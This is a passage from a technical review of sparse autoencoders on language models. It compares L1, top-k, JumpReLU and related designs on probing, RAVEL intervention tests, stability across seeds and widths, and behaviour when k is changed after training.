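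The tasks also differ. Both sets include professions, languages and product reviews, but Gao and colleagues also used question-answering and ethics datasets, on which GPT-2 small may represent little of the labelled concept. They call their measure "quite noisy". SAEBench's version is noisy too. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and found that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Karvonen and colleagues say their probing scores fall within a narrow range.

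The L1 result is probably not just noise. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, reports one-latent accuracies of 0.808 and 0.805 for L1 SAEs with 16,384 latents and L0 values of 914 and 1,290. The JumpReLU SAE that Chanin scored repeatedly, which has about 65,000 latents, averaged 0.722 on the same benchmark test. The SAEs differ in width, training data and L0, so this isn't a controlled comparison of designs. The L1 SAEs detect labelled concepts well, but they are hardly sparse. In the one with an L0 of 1,290, the average latent fires on 8% of tokens, and the L0 is more than half the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

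### Scores at several values of L0

A larger set of tasks gives steadier results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and SAEBench later added a probing test based on them. In Chanin's repeated runs, differences in one-latent accuracy as small as 0.004 were reliable.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* on batch top-k SAEs and on the public Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs, all for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column of the table below shows scores on RAVEL, an intervention test described in the next part.

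| SAE | Latents | L0 | One latent | Five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 16,000 | 22 | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.599 |
| JumpReLU | 16,000 | 82 | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.696 |
| JumpReLU | 16,000 | 176 | 0.768 | 0.813 | 0.721 |
| JumpReLU | 16,000 | 445 | 0.773 | 0.817 | 0.749 |
| Batch top-k | 16,000 | 400 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.729 |
| Batch top-k | 65,000 | 400 | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.740 |
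| Batch top-k | 65,000 | 800 | 0.768 | 0.813 | 0.745 |
| Batch top-k | 131,000 | 600 | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.751 |
| Batch top-k | 524,000 | 800 | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |

The batch top-k scores are averages over five training runs, and their L0 values are training targets. JumpReLU improves on every measure as L0 rises, but most of the gain in probing comes below an L0 of about 100. For batch top-k at a width of 65,000, doubling L0 from 400 to 800 changes both scores by about as much as they vary between runs. These results show no sign of a collapse at high L0, but Vafaii and colleagues trained the batch top-k SAEs on only 50 million tokens, after rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction. The JumpReLU SAEs were trained on at least 4 billion tokens, so their small lead isn't evidence that JumpReLU is the better design.

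### Three tests that change the latents

SAEBench has three intervention tests that bear on whether latents combine concepts.

**Spurious correlation removal.** A classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses will learn to use gender as well as profession. The tester sets the latents most associated with gender to zero (20 of them in the main results), then tests the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. If the removal raises accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is (81 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.6. Removing a composed latent for "female nurse" would also damage the information about profession.

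In **targeted probe perturbation**, researchers train one classifier for each of five professions, then remove the latents that matter most for the dentist classifier. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall for the other four. For example, if accuracy falls by 15 percentage points for the dentist classifier and by an average of 2 for the others, the score is 0.13.

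**RAVEL** ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. In one example, the tester copies some latents' activations from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" to try to make the language model say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. An optimization procedure chooses which latents to copy. The score averages *cause*, which measures how well the edit changes the intended attribute, and *isolation*, which measures how well it preserves the others. Copying no latents should score about 0.5, since it preserves the other attributes but doesn't change the intended one, and copying all of them should score about the same. A supervised method that learns its own directions reached 0.87, so the useful range is roughly 0.5 to 0.87.

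The L1 SAE came last on all three tests, behind both top-k and batch top-k. The ranking between those two was less clear. Matryoshka SAEs did best on all three at ordinary L0 values.

How strong this evidence is depends on the test. The spurious correlation and targeted probe perturbation scores tracked true quality poorly on artificial data, and Chanin found that they also give odd results during training. In batch top-k SAEs with k = 50 and k = 100, the spurious correlation score fell during training, even with only ten latents removed. The targeted probe perturbation score fell during training in every SAE when the test removed 50 or more latents. With 50 removed, this score averaged 0.094, but two individual scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

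RAVEL's results were much more consistent than those of the other two tests. Repeated runs on the same SAE varied so little that a difference of 0.004 was reliable. RAVEL needs a real language model, so nobody can check it against known features, but it is still the best evidence of the three that L1 SAEs separate concepts less well than top-k SAEs.

The L1 SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues also did worse on RAVEL. Those with L0 values of 914 and 1,290 scored 0.637 and 0.641, compared with 0.729 for the batch top-k SAE of the same width in the table. Too little training can't be the reason, since the L1 SAEs were trained on ten times as many tokens, and the one with an L0 of 1,290 did no better than a version trained on only 5 million. The studies used different text and prepared the activations differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

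L1 SAEs with a high L0 thus do well at detecting concepts but poorly at changing them separately. This can happen because a latent that fires on both the country and the language of a city can still help a classifier identify the country, but copying its activation changes both attributes. Also, when several latents each carry part of a feature, one may be enough for a classifier to detect it, but changing the feature requires finding the others too.

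### Do too few active latents force concepts together?

Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation scores were best at an L0 above 400, beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. They suggest that when few latents are active, each one has to combine several concepts.

The suggestion fits the theory for scarce k and the simulations in which latents became mixtures when L0 was too low. But the benefit of high L0 continues past the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate as correct for this layer. If composition were the whole explanation, the benefit should level off around there. Spurious correlation removal shows no benefit from L0 above 400, possibly because removing a fixed 20 latents removes a smaller share of a concept when more latents represent it.

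RAVEL's method could also favour high L0. The other two tests add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the intervention, so that only the chosen latents change. RAVEL leaves the error out, so any part of "Tokyo is in Japan" missing from the reconstruction never reaches the word "Paris". Karvonen and colleagues tried adding the error back and found that it often lowered the score by about 0.02, perhaps because the error for "Paris" still contained information about France. A higher L0 leaves less in the error and gives the optimization procedure more active latents to choose from.

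In the JumpReLU results, the cause half of the score rose from 0.51 at an L0 of 22 to 0.72 at an L0 of 445, while the isolation half rose only from 0.69 to 0.78. The larger gain in cause makes the main problem at low L0 look more like missing information than latents that combine attributes, which would be expected to hurt isolation most. The two halves can't be fully separated, however, because the procedure can trade worse isolation for better cause.

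Composition probably contributes at low L0, but better reconstruction could account for much of the rest. Comparing SAEs with different L0 but equal reconstruction error, and allowing RAVEL to copy only a fixed number of latents, would help separate these two explanations. A high L0 is not enough for a high score, since the L1 SAEs tested by Ghosh and colleagues had more active latents than any other SAE discussed here and still scored about 0.64.

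### Competition that takes overlap into account

Vafaii and colleagues built the batch top-k SAEs as a baseline for their method, BeFOND. BeFOND computes the latents for each input over several rounds instead of using an encoder. During these rounds, latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to finding wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof would make rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although the grass looks the same.

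A latent computed from a single weighted sum of the input provably can't, in general, give the exact probability that an overlapping feature is present. The proof covers L1, JumpReLU and batch top-k SAEs with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover top-k SAEs, which rank latents but can still keep both the rain latent and the sprinkler latent if both are large.

With 524,000 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for batch top-k, and 0.789 on one-latent probing, compared with 0.773. The method also changes how the decoder learns, so the suppression may not explain the higher scores. A second baseline that also worked in repeated rounds, but trained its decoder with a standard optimizer, scored only 0.685 on RAVEL. Higher scores than batch top-k's are therefore possible on these activations, but a more careful form of competition does not guarantee them. BeFOND also takes 12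 to 14 times as long to train as batch top-k.

### How far the effects of one latent spread

Gao and colleagues devised a measure called ablation sparsity that, unlike the tests described so far, needs no labels. They reasoned that if a language model's computations are sparse, removing one natural feature should change the model's predictions for only a few tokens.

For a given position in a text, they set each active latent to zero in turn and recorded the change in the model's score for every token in the vocabulary, at that position and later ones, for 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. If $v$ is the resulting list of changes, the effective number of affected entries is

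$$\left(\frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}\right)^2.$$

If four entries change by 1 and the rest don't change, this gives (4/2)² = 4. Dividing by the length of the list gives the share of entries that changed.

Removing one latent from SAEs on GPT-2 small affected an effective 10% to 14% of the vocabulary. Removing one entry of the activation vector affected 60%, close to the 64% expected of random changes. Latents therefore have much more specific effects than raw entries. Still, 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens, so the effects of latents are sparse only by comparison. Many tiny changes can also add up to a large effective number.

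The effects of removing a latent became sparser as k grew, as expected if latents at small k combine several features. The sparsity measure doesn't change when all the effects shrink by the same factor, so the trend isn't simply due to each latent contributing less when more are active. The trend reversed at k = 512, where many latents are dense. The comparison varied k and width but not the training rule, so it supports the concern about small k but doesn't show whether L1 SAEs avoid the problem.

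### Concepts that need more than one latent

In every row of the table, probing accuracy was 0.04 to 0.05 higher with five latents than with one. The gain was about the same at L0s of 22 and 445, and for batch top-k and JumpReLU SAEs. In tests on JumpReLU SAEs for the larger Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues also found that classifiers improved with more latents.

Part of this gain probably comes from distributed features, but part may arise because one label can cover several features. For example, "starts with L" may cover separate features for the capital and lowercase letter. Probing accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

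Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on eight latents each, then tested them on altered text. The eight latents used to detect the phrase "living room" included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for mentions of living rooms made that classifier more accurate on the altered text. But the researchers concluded that another classifier, which recognized which historical figures were politicians, needed all eight of its latents.

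Even a good set of latents may not capture all the network's information about a concept. Logistic regression on the full activation vector generally did better than classifiers built on SAE latents, including when training data were scarce or some labels were wrong. These experiments used JumpReLU SAEs, and a replication on Llama-3.1-8B used top-k SAEs, so the shortfall isn't limited to L1-penalized SAEs.

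Labels exist for very few of the concepts an SAE might represent. One-latent probing on 35 tasks examines at most 35 latents, or 0.05% of those in an SAE with 65,536. RAVEL covers six attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. Most of the labels are also broad, such as a text's language or a person's profession. An SAE that correctly divided dentistry into several narrower features could score lower than one with a single latent for dentists, even if the language model uses the narrower features. Such tests rest on strong assumptions about which features are natural, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge about their own probes.

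## Whether the same latents return when the seed, the width or k changes

Another way to test latents, without labels, is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which sets its initial weights. If the latents are the language model's own units, the second SAE should learn them too. Latents that don't return must depend on something besides the language model. A latent's return is weaker evidence that it is one of the model's own units, because a training rule could lead every run to the same wrong latents.

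### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,204 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

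Other studies compare only decoder directions and match each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if two latents have the same one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods produced almost identical sets of matched latents.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one SAE's directions at random, and no latent had a match. But 0.7 still corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In the earlier example of the word "short", the general latent's decoder direction $g$ and the absorbing latent's direction $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$ have a similarity of 0.707, so they would count as a match. Most real matches seem to be closer than that. For top-k SAEs with k = 64 or 128, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation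 of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

### How many latents return with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k SAEs from different random seeds, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. After the researchers trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

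Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test where the average was 0.72. Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. Latents that returned in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run evidently lacks some interpretable latents that another run would produce.

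The shared fraction fell as width or k increased, and rose with longer training. Ghosh and colleagues also found that training data mattered when they compared batch top-k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The fraction of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference much earlier, so two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well with mostly different latents. Some latents almost never returned even with much more training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the fraction of such latents levelled off at about 8%.

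These seed comparisons may overstate how reproducible latents are. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed, and Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match.

### L1 and top-k at the same sparsity

Paulo and Belrose found that L1 and Gated SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more latents across seeds than top-k SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues later compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%.

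| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Batch top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| Top-k trained at many values of k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At an L0 of just over 60, 81% of L1 latents were stable, compared with 52% of top-k latents. Differences in reconstruction can't explain the whole gap, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 reconstructed almost as well as the top-k SAE with k = 32, and its latents were still considerably more stable.

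They suspect that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence, since top-k and batch top-k gave nearly identical results. But the SAE trained at many values of k also has a hard limit, and it was more stable and better at reconstruction than the ordinary top-k SAE with k = 32.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached the opposite ranking. They paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the similarities of the decoder directions:

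| Language model | Top-k | Batch top-k | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

However, they compared each design at whichever setting gave it the highest consistency, not at equal sparsity. For top-k on Pythia, that was k = 20, the lowest value they tried. The L1 SAEs also had many latents that rarely or never fired. These dead latents are unlikely to converge on the same direction in every run, so they lower the average. If live latents had an average similarity of 0.8 and dead ones 0.1, an SAE with 47% dead latents would score 0.47. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes collapsed latents by counting a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a similarity above 0.1.

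Dead latents can't explain all of the differences in score, because the Gated SAEs had few of them and still scored below top-k. But the L1 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had almost no unstable latents, so they can't have had many dead ones. L1 latents seem more reproducible when the SAEs are trained well and compared at equal sparsity, although both comparisons at equal sparsity used GPT-2.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from top-k. They adapt a theorem under which two sets of directions must be identical, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents and the data cover enough combinations of latents. For n latents, the theorem uses $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples, which is about $10^{133}$ for 16,384 latents and k = 20. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct perfectly. For both reasons, we can conclude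 little from the theorem about SAEs for language models.

### Are stable latents truer?

Some evidence suggests that stability reflects the language model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of top-k SAE on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the fraction of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had high explanation scores. In the trained model, removing a set of stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable latents, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

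An unstable latent can still be accurate. Song and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to the directions learned in other runs. With more latents than features, each SAE learned several latents that closely matched the same feature, and these latents differed between runs.

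Gerasimov and colleagues propose that latents may also be unstable because many features lie in a small subspace. They simulated 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Top-k SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to produce all the others, so accurate reconstruction doesn't identify the true ones.

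In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs spanned similar subspaces, but these subspaces had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. This agreement is therefore much less specific than agreement on a plane. Lim and colleagues found that latents with many similar neighbours in their own SAE were more stable, and that their matches fired on the same tokens. They had expected these latents to be less stable, because a crowded region would allow many alternative sets of directions.

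Latents can be stable across seeds without matching the true features. For the coloured shapes, top-k training with k = 2 favours neither separate nor composed latents, so different seeds can lead to different solutions. In a wide SAE, the L1 penalty favours composed latents, so separate runs should agree on them even though they are less like the true features. The penalty also discourages distributed features, which should make latents both more stable and more accurate. Both effects could contribute to the greater stability of L1 SAEs, and their high absorption scores suggest that the first effect, which makes latents less accurate, is real.

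Gerasimov and colleagues came close to testing whether stability makes latents more useful. They pooled latents from many top-k runs, built a new SAE from the 16,384 that returned most often, and trained it briefly. Its latents were much more reproducible than those of an ordinary top-k SAE, but the tests detected little other change. It reconstructed about as well, and its explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell slightly. Its one-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.673, a smaller gain than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference.

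Stability is also a doubtful guide to the choice of k. In SAEs for Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents returned in both other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, which is half the number of dimensions in the model's activations, 69% of the latents were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones returned. Stability alone would therefore favor the smallest k. But on artificial data with a true L0 of 8, Song and colleagues found that recovery of the features fell faster as k dropped below 8 than as it rose above 8. They advise choosing a k slightly too large if the true L0 is unknown.

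### What a wider SAE does to the same latents

Changing the width tests L1 latents harder than changing the seed does. If these latents were the language model's units, a wider SAE should keep the latents of a narrower one and add others. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They trained all eight with a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose describe them as L1 SAEs. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

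Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by stitching, which means copying latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the narrower SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new latent has to replace the similar ones instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so they divided the latents by whether their highest similarity to any latent in the narrower SAE was above or below 0.7.

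Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest latents in the narrowest SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the narrowest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. This is consistent with the idea that a wider SAE simply adds units to the narrower SAE's list.

Some of the replacement latents from the wider SAE were more specific versions of one general latent, but others resembled several latents in the narrower SAE at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Swapping groups of similar latents from the wider SAE into the narrower one almost always lowered L0, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

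Leask and colleagues then tried to break latents into parts by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

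GPT-2 may still have a separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include something specific to each latent. It also had only one part for every 21 directions, so it had to rely on parts that many latents share. Related concepts may have similar directions in the language model without being combinations of one another. However, the capital E part of the Einstein latent looks like a result of absorption.

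Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching, but not the decomposition, on two JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and got similar results with a lower threshold of 0.4. Their experiments show that L1 latents can return reliably with a new seed and still change with width. They used batch top-k only for the meta-SAE, so the experiments don't show whether top-k latents change more or less than L1 latents. Testing that would require stitching and decomposing top-k SAEs of several widths at the same L0.

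### Changing k after training

Gao and colleagues also changed k in a trained top-k SAE, without retraining it, and measured the reconstruction error at each new value. The error fell as k rose to the value used in training and a little beyond, then became much worse. The language model's predictions worsened less. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k. In an L1 SAE, by contrast, the reconstruction kept improving until they had included every latent with a positive activation.

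The two tied latents from the "short" example, which have no error at k = 1, show one way this can happen.

| Input | Reconstruction with k = 1 | Error | Reconstruction with k = 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | $g$ | 0 | $1.5g + 0.5s$ | 0.5 |
| $g + s$ | $g + s$ | 0 | $2g + s$ | 1 |

With k = 2, both latents fire and the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction twice, whereas separate latents for $g$ and $s$ would have no error. The absorbed solution works only because the ranking turns off one of the two latents.

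Absorption may not be the main cause in real SAEs. The reconstruction loss doesn't train activations outside the top k, so including them can add error whatever the latents represent. *Beyond the Hard Budget* addresses this lack of training with a penalty.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Multi-TopK, trains the same SAE at two values of k. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the reconstruction error with k active latents, the loss is

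$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

This was enough to make the reconstruction keep improving at every k tested, though it was slightly worse at the original k. It also made the ranking less important. An ordinary top-k SAE with a fixed threshold in place of the ranking reconstructed just as well below its trained L0 but worse above it. After Multi-TopK training, the ranking and the threshold worked about equally well both below and above the trained L0. Too large a k is therefore harmful mainly because of how the latents were trained, and a small change to the loss can prevent the harm.

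Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, train an SAE on the reconstruction error averaged over every number of active latents from 1 to 128. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or outperformed top-k and batch top-k SAEs trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. When they lowered k in an ordinary SAE trained at 128, many more latents fired less than once in 100,000 tokens, presumably because those latents had rarely ranked near the top. Their SAE kept more of its latents in use. Batch top-k depended less on its trained k when k was raised, and its reconstruction kept improving as L0 rose from 128 to 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to batch training, which already varies the number of active latents from token to token.

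The SAE trained at many values of k in the stability table uses this method, so the method seems to reduce dependence on the seed as well as on k. Training at a single fixed k may therefore cause part of the instability of ordinary top-k latents. But including very small values of k could also make composed latents more likely. For the coloured shapes, only composed latents have no error at both k = 1 and k = 2, so averaging over the two values favours them. Multi-TopK doesn't add this pressure, because its second value of k is larger than the first.
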